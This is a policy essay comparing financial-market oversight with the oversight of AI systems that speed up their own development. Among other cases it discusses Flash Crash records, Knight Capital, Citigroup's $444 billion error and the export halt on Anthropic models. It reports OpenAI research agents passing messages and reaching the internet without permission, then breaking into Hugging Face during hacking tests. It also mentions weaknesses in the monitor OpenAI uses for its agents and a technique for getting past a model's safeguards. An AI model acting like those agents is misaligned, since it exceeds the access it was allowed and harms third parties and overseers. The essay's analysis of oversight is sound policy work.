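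On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what would end the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Traders know the answers to such questions before a market halt begins.

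The restart came in stages. On 26 June, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 companies and agencies were approved, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). A second letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

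Anthropic had used the time to train a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. So the halt produced a specific improvement, though a modest one if weaker models could already do what the filter prevents. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what had changed to address the government's concern about foreign nationals, the stated subject of the order.

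Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, which could prevent some future halts by moving testing before release. The president's executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers to share a model with the government up to 30 days before releasing it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit a model if they don't follow that process. The threat may well make voluntary testing more common, but a company still cannot know in advance which test result would lead to a ban.

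An agreed trigger would help with that. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would rate each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A government could require a model to be suspended if a technique scored above a certain level, but it would need its own testers to do the scoring, or the developer would again be declaring its own threshold.

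Such a scale would cover misuse by customers and has little to do with AI speeding up its own development. The June order did not address that speedup either. It barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models to build the next ones.

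## Whether overseers can see what they need to see

A government can only halt a model it knows about. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic had released the model. But a company may use a model to speed up AI research for months before anyone outside can try it, and may never release it. Financial regulators have twice lacked the records to explain a sudden swing in prices, and got better records only afterwards.

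### Why the stock market's audit trail took ten years

In 2010 no American regulator could follow a trader's orders from the futures market into the stock market. The CFTC had an audit trail for futures, but each stock exchange kept its own records in its own format, and FINRA collected another set from brokers. The records shared no customer identifier, so someone who traded through three brokers could look like three people. The SEC's staff had to gather and combine the records before analysing them, which is one reason the joint report on the Flash Crash took nearly five months.

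The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, replaced this patchwork for shares and listed options. It records each order from the moment a broker receives it until it trades or expires, including every change, cancellation and transfer to another firm. Firms submit each day's records by the next morning. A code links each order to the customer who placed it, so an investigator can see one person placing and cancelling orders through several brokers.

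The Consolidated Audit Trail does not cover futures, so neither the mutual fund's sale of 6 May 2010 nor Navinder Sarao's false orders would appear in it. To explain a similar crash today, the SEC would still have to combine its records with the CFTC's.

Much of the delay came from how the SEC set the project up. It told the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together, hire someone to build it and work out who would pay. The exchanges compete with each other, and they had little to gain from an expensive tool for policing themselves and their customers. They chose Thesys Technologies as the contractor in January 2017, missed the first reporting deadline that November, and replaced Thesys with FINRA in 2019.

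Privacy was another obstacle. In September 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings, which made it harder to justify a database holding personal details of American investors. The SEC dropped the plan to collect Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring most customers' names, addresses and birth years. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to ask the broker who the customer is. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* still calls the CAT "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs" in finance. The institute had filed a brief against the SEC in a lawsuit over the CAT's funding.

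That lawsuit concerned a 2023 SEC order that let exchanges pass all of their CAT costs on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck the order down in July 2025. According to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*, the judges found that the SEC had not explained why exchanges could now pass on all of their costs, and that it had relied on cost estimates from 2016 although the real costs were much higher. The ruling left the CAT intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

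The SEC has since tried to make the CAT cheaper. It approved cost-saving measures in September 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that it also adopted a two-year funding model, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers on either side. In February 2026, the SEC refused a request from the trading firm Citadel Securities to immediately stop the CAT's operators from spending money collected under the old plan, according to *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026). By May, Citadel Securities and a trade group were challenging another SEC order in the same appeals court, and SIFMA asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). Regulators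 now have the data, but the industry is still fighting over who pays for it sixteen years after the Flash Crash.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and climbed back within about twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. This was a very large move for one of the world's most heavily traded markets, and regulators had no routine access to records of who had been trading.

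To explain the sharp swing in Treasury prices on October 15, 2014, staff from the Treasury, the SEC, the CFTC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to get data from trading platforms and the futures exchange. They published their report nine months later, in July 2015, and found no single cause.

Since July 2017, brokers that belong to FINRA have had to report their Treasury trades to a system called TRACE. That was less than three years after the swing, compared with ten for the CAT. TRACE already collected reports of corporate bond trades, so FINRA could extend an existing system. But the largest banks that trade Treasuries and don't belong to FINRA did not have to report until September 2022. TRACE also records only completed trades, so it would miss the cancelled orders that reveal spoofing.

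### What outsiders would need to know about AI

In markets, regulators could see prices but not the orders behind them. Outsiders know even less about AI research, because they may not know that a model exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Much of the activity in July's break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anyone who judged the pace of AI by public releases would have missed both models.

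Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks still comes from the companies developing it. To judge for themselves whether AI research is speeding up, overseers would need at least the following.

| What overseers need | What it would show | What California and New York require |
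|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models | How fast capabilities are rising | No regular report |
| The date staff get each model | How long overseers have between models | No regular report |
| Computing power by purpose | How much goes to capabilities and how much to safety | No regular report |
| The share of research AI does | Whether AI is causing the acceleration | No regular report |
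| Serious incidents | Whether the developer's controls are failing | A report within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But an official could not calculate an acceleration factor from these summaries, because they describe the developer's own assessment rather than provide the data behind it.

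The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A serious break-in by AI agents that hurt nobody might not qualify. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has work to do, including making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

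### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn is probably the closest look any outsider has had at the data in the first four rows. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and the dates when models became available to most employees. Researchers also explained what the numbers meant. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

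It still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. An auditor would need this information to enforce a cap on capabilities research, so the decision should worry supporters of a cap, whatever the reason for it.

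METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether its findings depended significantly on it. The findings did depend significantly on the missing evidence, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

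Mowshowitz and others rely on METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to argue that the acceleration could continue, but the public cannot check the evidence for that finding.

METR disclosed in its review of 5 November that Anthropic had expressed less confidence about the speedup in its private risk report than in the public version of 14 August. The twelve-week delay is fairly short by the standards of financial regulation, but it is longer than the shortest waiting period Amodei proposes. Under a rule with that waiting period, a developer could have started using a new model for research before the public learned of the doubt.

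METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to test the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld almost nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

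The pilot study was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The autumn assessment was about how fast a company was improving its models, something competitors also want to know. Three exercises are too few to establish a pattern, but companies may be more willing to share information about safety than about how fast they are improving their models, which overseers of self-acceleration need to know.

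### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access as part of its plan for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

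*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month earlier, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is socially too close to the companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client's staff would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

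The complaint about authority has held up best, because Anthropic dropped the compute check and METR could not stop it. The complaint about independence is less convincing as a prediction. Weeks before a huge share offering, METR published a finding that Anthropic may already have crossed its own warning threshold. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR warns that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions, a risk that a bank supervisor does not face.

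The team was also small. It could assess one question at one developer, but it would need many more people to follow every frontier developer continuously.

### The case for keeping the evidence private

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument serves its commercial interests, but it is also fair on safety grounds. If a rival learned which methods had doubled Anthropic's speed, it might double its own, and overseers would then have two fast developers to follow. Training details can also help thieves and hostile governments.

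But every reader then has to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop this way. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control, and Cotra thinks that people who talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assume a science that does not yet exist. Financial auditors check figures against rules that other accountants know, whereas outside AI researchers first have to see the evidence and argue about what it means.

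Anthropic's argument is about helping rivals, so it could still give the evidence to a government agency that keeps it confidential. Confidential records can also lead to public research. Kirilenko and colleagues used the CFTC's records of individual accounts to study the Flash Crash, and published their findings without naming the traders. SB 53 already treats incident reports as confidential, and California is to publish anonymous summaries of them each year from 2027. Anonymity will be difficult, though, because only a handful of companies are large enough to report. The Flash Crash study covered 15,000 accounts, which made it possible to hide a single trader, but if one of five AI developers had doubled its speed, readers could probably guess which one.

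The agency would also have to keep secrets well, and it would become an attractive target for spies. The SEC's experience in 2017 is not reassuring. After the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, developers may also worry that officials will react clumsily to what they read, and a company that expects candour to lead to a ban has a reason to measure less.

The other reply is to compel disclosure. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, and METR has made the committee's job easier by publishing a table of what Anthropic withheld. A regulator would need a statute to give it that power. But companies can fight subpoenas in court, and nobody can subpoena a record that a company never made. Subpoenas are probably more useful for checking regular reports than for replacing them.

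### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the account of 16 July, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission |
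| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds a serious compromise of an internal system and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent and says it has told law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was |
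| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI learned of the attack almost by accident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed login credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Until then, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI, which owned the attacker, was unaware of the attack.

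OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened, well inside either state's deadline. Most of the delay came earlier. The company received its first security alert 22 days before it detected the activity that led it to Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed related behaviour about a month before that, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

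A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does little about this. A duty to report near misses might have done more. If OpenAI had been given 72 hours to report the compromise it found on 5 July, it would have had to tell a regulator by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have come as late as 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Three days is very little time for an official to act, but a competent one could at least have asked why the tests had resumed.

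The public learned details slowly even after 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was ongoing, and that by 24 July other AI executives were demanding more detail. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, when OpenAI's account consisted of seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

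Hugging Face then had to correct its account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to how long the attack lasted, what data was involved and what part third parties played. These were reasonable mistakes for an early report. They suggest that a law should require a short notice quickly and a full account later, and should not punish a company for correcting its first version.

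OpenAI published its full account 36 days after its announcement, whereas the SEC and CFTC staffs took 147 days in 2010. But OpenAI was investigating itself. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research, which examined how the agents had behaved. METR has since published its own investigation. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

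OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company had not applied them to these tests. This monitoring gap matters for AI R&D automation in general, because companies could easily watch their internal research agents less closely than the chatbots they sell.

### Who should hold the data

Reporting requirements for AI should be in place before a crisis. Market regulators could wait because trading in 2020 still resembled trading in 2010. An AI version of the Consolidated Audit Trail that took ten years would be useless, and even the three years it took to extend TRACE, the bond-trade reporting system, would be too slow if AI research keeps accelerating.

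Measuring an acceleration requires records from before it began. Kirilenko and colleagues could compare the Flash Crash with ordinary trading because the CFTC had records of the days before it. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration because the company had data going back to March 2024. A developer can retest old models it has kept, but it cannot go back and record how its researchers used their computing power last year.

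An AI reporting duty could be much simpler than the CAT. The CAT has to combine a huge number of orders from more than a thousand firms, while there are only a few frontier developers. METR was able to produce an estimate from Anthropic's data in eleven weeks. A quarterly report covering the first four rows of the earlier table would be a few pages long. Companies would define some terms differently, especially the share of research that AI does, so early figures would be hard to compare across companies. Each company's trend would still be informative if it kept its definitions fixed.

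The CAT's history is a good argument against letting the reporting firms run the system together. They would have to agree on its design and cost, and each would gain from delay. Firms running a standards authority would have the same incentive to delay. A single government database of everything would create a different problem by putting several developers' most valuable secrets in one place.

A better arrangement would leave the detailed records with each developer, under a legal duty to keep them unaltered for some years, and send only the short report to an agency such as CAISI. Embedded evaluators could check the report against the records, and the agency could demand the records if something looked wrong. SB 53 has a small version of this. A developer that removes trade secrets from the safety documents it must publish has to describe and justify the omission and keep the full text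 for five years.

Outside researchers would still need to see some of the evidence, or Cotra's problem would remain. A law could require the agency to publish the figures after a delay of perhaps a year, when they would be less useful to rivals. Methods lose their commercial value sooner when AI research moves faster, which weakens the case for keeping old data secret.

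## Whether duties on firms can do what outside supervision is too slow to do

A regulator that cannot keep up with events can require firms to install controls in advance and punish those that don't. The controls then work at machine speed, while the regulator inspects them and investigates failures at its own pace. Regulators in the United States and Europe rely heavily on such duties for algorithmic trading. Similar duties on AI firms could help a lot in controlling what research agents do, but much less in controlling how fast models improve.

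### Checks before every order

Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without routing them through the broker's systems. This was called "naked" access when no controls checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for orders it might not see, and some brokers trusted the customer to have proper controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

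The rule ended naked access by making brokers check every order before it reaches the exchange. The broker's systems have to block an order if it:

- would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset financial limit;
- looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another order;
- would break a rule that applies before trading, such as a ban on that customer buying a particular share.

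According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, even when a person typed in the order.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can use software from another company that is independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. It can delegate some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the customer better. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

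The SEC leaves each broker to choose its own financial limits. The broker has to be able to justify them and is supposed to change them when the customer's business changes. The rule therefore needs little updating as trading gets faster. It depends mainly on orders having a size and a price.

European law has more detailed rules on how firms develop their trading programs, set out in RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II. A firm has to test a program away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management has to approve each launch or substantial update. The firm also needs a kill switch that cancels all its outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year it has to assess its own systems and write a report for senior management to approve. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

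### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for its router, the program that splits orders up and sends the pieces to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and it did not retest the function.

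In the last days of July, a technician copying the new code onto the router's eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began running Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending out pieces of orders that were already complete. While trying to find the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades.

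The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. Knight's main risk monitor relied on a person to watch it and to know the limits, which the screen didn't show.

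The chief executive's certificate was defective too. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

Knight's case is weak evidence against the rule because Knight failed to comply with it. The rule required a firm-wide limit that would block orders automatically, which would have stopped the router much sooner. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. No outsider seems to have tested Knight's compliance beforehand. One accident also cannot show how many others the rule prevented.

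In October 2013, more than 14 months after the accident, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. By then, Knight's parent company had merged with a competitor. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the loss was probably a much stronger warning to other brokers. But fifteen years after the SEC adopted the rule, some brokers still set unreasonable limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

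### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the quantity box and created a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that a trader was allowed to override.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives enough detail to work out roughly what happened to the rest of the basket:

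| What happened to the orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| The order system blocked them | $248 billion |
| The trading program blocked them immediately | $7 billion |
| The trading program suspended them later | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them | $25 billion |
| They went through | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, but human monitoring worked much less well. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders. By then several European share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

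The most important missing control was a block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The firm had also raised the threshold for one automatic suspension when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The second fine was that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Together the fines were larger than Citigroup's trading loss, which makes them a stronger deterrent than Knight's penalty, but they came two years after the mistake.

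The Prudential Regulation Authority repeatedly told Citigroup between 2018 and 2022 that its trading controls were poor. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its own audit and risk staff identified in that period, but not enough to prevent the accident. Close supervision therefore did not guarantee good controls either. A regulator may need to penalize a firm or restrict its activities when it first finds that an important control is missing.

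### The rule that futures regulators dropped

The Market Access Rule does not cover futures. In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed its own rules for automated trading, known as Regulation AT. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the proposal would have done three main things:

- Some automated traders would have had to register with the CFTC, even if they held no customers' money.
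- They would have had to give the CFTC their source code, the instructions that make up their trading programs, without a subpoena.
- Trading firms, brokers and exchanges would all have needed specified risk controls.

Access to source code was the most contentious issue. Under the first version, CFTC staff could have obtained the code by asking for it. A revised version in November 2016 required the commissioners to vote first, either on a subpoena or on a simpler demand called a special call, according to JD Supra. The Futures Industry Association (FIA), which represents futures firms, still objected. Its president told Markets Media that its members supported stronger risk controls but could not support this provision.

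Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, made the strongest case against letting the CFTC demand firms' source code by special call. A firm can challenge the demands in a subpoena, but it would have had no such chance with a special call. Both needed a commissioners' vote, so the special call would not have been faster. Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, since hackers had recently broken into other financial regulators' networks. And if American regulators could demand source code this way, the United States would find it harder to object when China did the same to American companies.

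Some of Giancarlo's warnings were exaggerated. He called the rule a threat to Americans' liberty and imagined governments seeking the code behind people's tweets. Crow and Cushing thought some of the opposition was overwrought but that opponents still had the better argument, because the CFTC could already get the code with a subpoena.

The 2016 presidential election put the proposal in doubt. WatersTechnology's *The Death Knell Sounds for Reg AT's Source-Code Provision* predicted that Giancarlo would gain influence when the CFTC's chairman left, and he later led the agency. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT.

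The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) took its place. Its three principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to put risk controls on all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The rules and controls only have to be "reasonably designed" for their purpose.

One reading is that the industry captured its regulator. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), the new proposal was based on extensive discussions with FIA members and others in the market. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), Behnam complained that the principles only restated what exchanges already did. Even Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who supported the change, said the new proposal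 "merely codifies" existing practice. Behnam also pointed out that the CFTC had withdrawn Regulation AT without studying how risk controls had performed that April, when the price of an oil contract fell below zero for the first time.

The CFTC may instead have sensibly retreated from a bad proposal. Tarbert argued that the proposal's list of controls, which dated from 2015, would have stayed fixed while markets changed. Futures volumes had already grown by more than half since 2015. Dan Berkovitz voted against the withdrawal and thought the new principles would probably have no practical effect. But Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading*, also conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far". He later voted for the final principles as an incremental step. By 2025 he was arguing that AI regulators should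 also rely on principles that don't depend on a particular technology, according to Norm Ai (2026).

Both readings are partly right. The CFTC lost little by giving up the special call, because it kept its power to issue subpoenas. Dropping the required controls on trading firms is harder to defend. The SEC had imposed similar duties on stockbrokers without fixing the limits in advance, so the CFTC could have kept the duties without writing a list that would become outdated.

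AI regulators could make the same mistake by combining ordinary safety controls and a demand for a developer's most valuable secrets in one rule. The developer would have a good argument against handing over its model weights or training methods, and might use it to defeat the whole rule. It would be safer to put the safety controls in a separate rule and let a regulator demand secrets only through a process that the developer can challenge.

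### The same duties for an AI developer

An AI research agent that can start experiments and change code without any automatic check is much like a broker's customer with naked access, whose orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's controls. The developer is responsible for what the agent does but may not see it in time to stop it. A law could require the developer to put controls between its agents and its computers, as brokers must do between their customers and the exchange.

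The most important control would be a safety check before internal deployment. The developer's computers would not run a new model for research until the required tests were complete and a named officer had approved the results. The system could identify each model by a fingerprint of its exact weights, as in one proposal for a waiting period. The check would apply automatically to every new model, so it wouldn't depend on a regulator finding out that the model existed.

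The rule about exclusive control matters even more here than in trading. Neither the researchers who want to use a model nor the agents themselves should be able to change the check or switch it off. The check should also cover every team. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards on its public products to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Citigroup made a similar mistake when it put a block on baskets in New York but not in London.

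Knight's experience suggests that the responsible officer should approve each model, as the European rules require for trading programs. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, four months before the technician installed the faulty update. A developer might start using several new models between annual certificates. The officer should also have to state which tests the developer ran and the results, because a general statement about having processes is easy to sign without checking anything.

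Outside audits could catch problems that the officer missed. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and the companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of this month. AI developers would be starting earlier than Knight, which had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls only after its accident. But a year is a long time between audits if AI is progressing twice as fast as before, so an auditor should also check the controls whenever a developer deploys a significantly more capable model.

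Auditors would need to look for missing controls as well as test existing ones. In 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the part of the business that later made the $444 billion mistake, and rated them 79% effective overall. Four years later its London desk still had no block on the total value of a basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed a trade through all of them.

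An auditor could run a drill at an AI developer in which a staff member tries to use an unapproved model for research, first through the normal route and then through every other route the auditor can find. If any attempt succeeded, the developer would have to fix the gap before using the next model. The drill would take much less time than a full audit, and a regulator could repeat it without warning.

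### What a developer cannot cap

Before a broker sends an order for 300 shares at $20, a computer can calculate that it is worth $6,000 and compare that with a limit almost instantly. There is no agreed way to measure how much a model will contribute to its successor. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's past acceleration was very uncertain, and it covered the whole company, not one model. A model's contribution also depends on a company's researchers and computing power, so the same model might help one company much more than another.

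A check before internal deployment could confirm that a model had passed its safety tests, but it could not block a model for speeding up research too much. A law could instead limit quantities that computers can measure, such as the computing power agents use without a person's approval or the number of agents working on one project. The developer's systems could enforce these limits at machine speed, which would help contain an agent that was doing something dangerous.

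They would be a rough way to limit acceleration, though. A better model can do more research with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would become looser over time unless someone kept lowering it. Citigroup's threshold from the start of the pandemic shows how easily a firm can forget to do that.

Trading firms and AI developers also have different incentives. Quintenz argued that exchanges and trading firms control most risks out of self-interest, and Knight's loss shows why they might. An AI developer has a similar reason to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. But it wants its models to speed up research, so a limit on acceleration would restrict something it is trying to achieve.

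Regulators would also find it harder to tell when a developer had broken the rules. Knight's mistake was easy to notice because it moved share prices and cost the firm $460 million in one morning. If a developer skipped a safety check on an internal model, the only effect might be that it finished its next model sooner, and a regulator that investigated only after accidents might never find out.

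## Whether overseers can become faster

A regulator trying to find out whether a developer had skipped a safety check on an internal model would have to search far more records than its staff could read. AI could do much of that searching, so it might help overseers work faster even as they struggle to keep up with it. Market regulators have tried something similar, using software to monitor trading. The software helped them see what had happened in a market, but they still took years to write rules and punish offenders.

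### What the SEC bought from a trading firm

The consolidated tape, the usual record of American share trading, left out most trades of fewer than 100 shares. It also gave only the best prices on each exchange, not the orders waiting at other prices. Flanagan (2014) explains in *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* that the tape was not detailed enough to reconstruct an event like the Flash Crash.

In 2013 the SEC began using the Market Information Data Analytics System, or MIDAS. FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system* reports that it runs on software from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm. MIDAS collects the detailed data feeds that exchanges sell to professional traders, which show the orders displayed on each exchange and every change, cancellation and trade. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) puts the volume at about a billion records a day from 13 exchanges. Staff can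 analyse thousands of stocks at once over periods of six months or a year. BigDATAwire (2015) reported that the system cost $2.5 million a year to run, about a fifth of the penalty the SEC imposed on Knight Capital.

With MIDAS, the SEC's staff could quickly rebuild the list of waiting orders in a share as it stood at any moment. In 2010, they had to collect records from each exchange to do this. FINRA also uses automated programs to search billions of records a day for patterns that suggest manipulation.

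But MIDAS did not identify the traders. Themis Trading's *Good Data Bad Data Part I* (2014) quotes the SEC admitting that, without data on trading accounts, it had to use rough proxies to study high-frequency trading. An analyst could see a burst of cancelled orders but not who had sent them, and the stock market's audit trail was still years away.

Rules and prosecutions remained slow. Regulation SCI came more than a year after MIDAS started, and Navinder Sarao was not sentenced until 2020. Better data can help with both, but it does not shorten a public comment period or a court case.

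### How many people it would take

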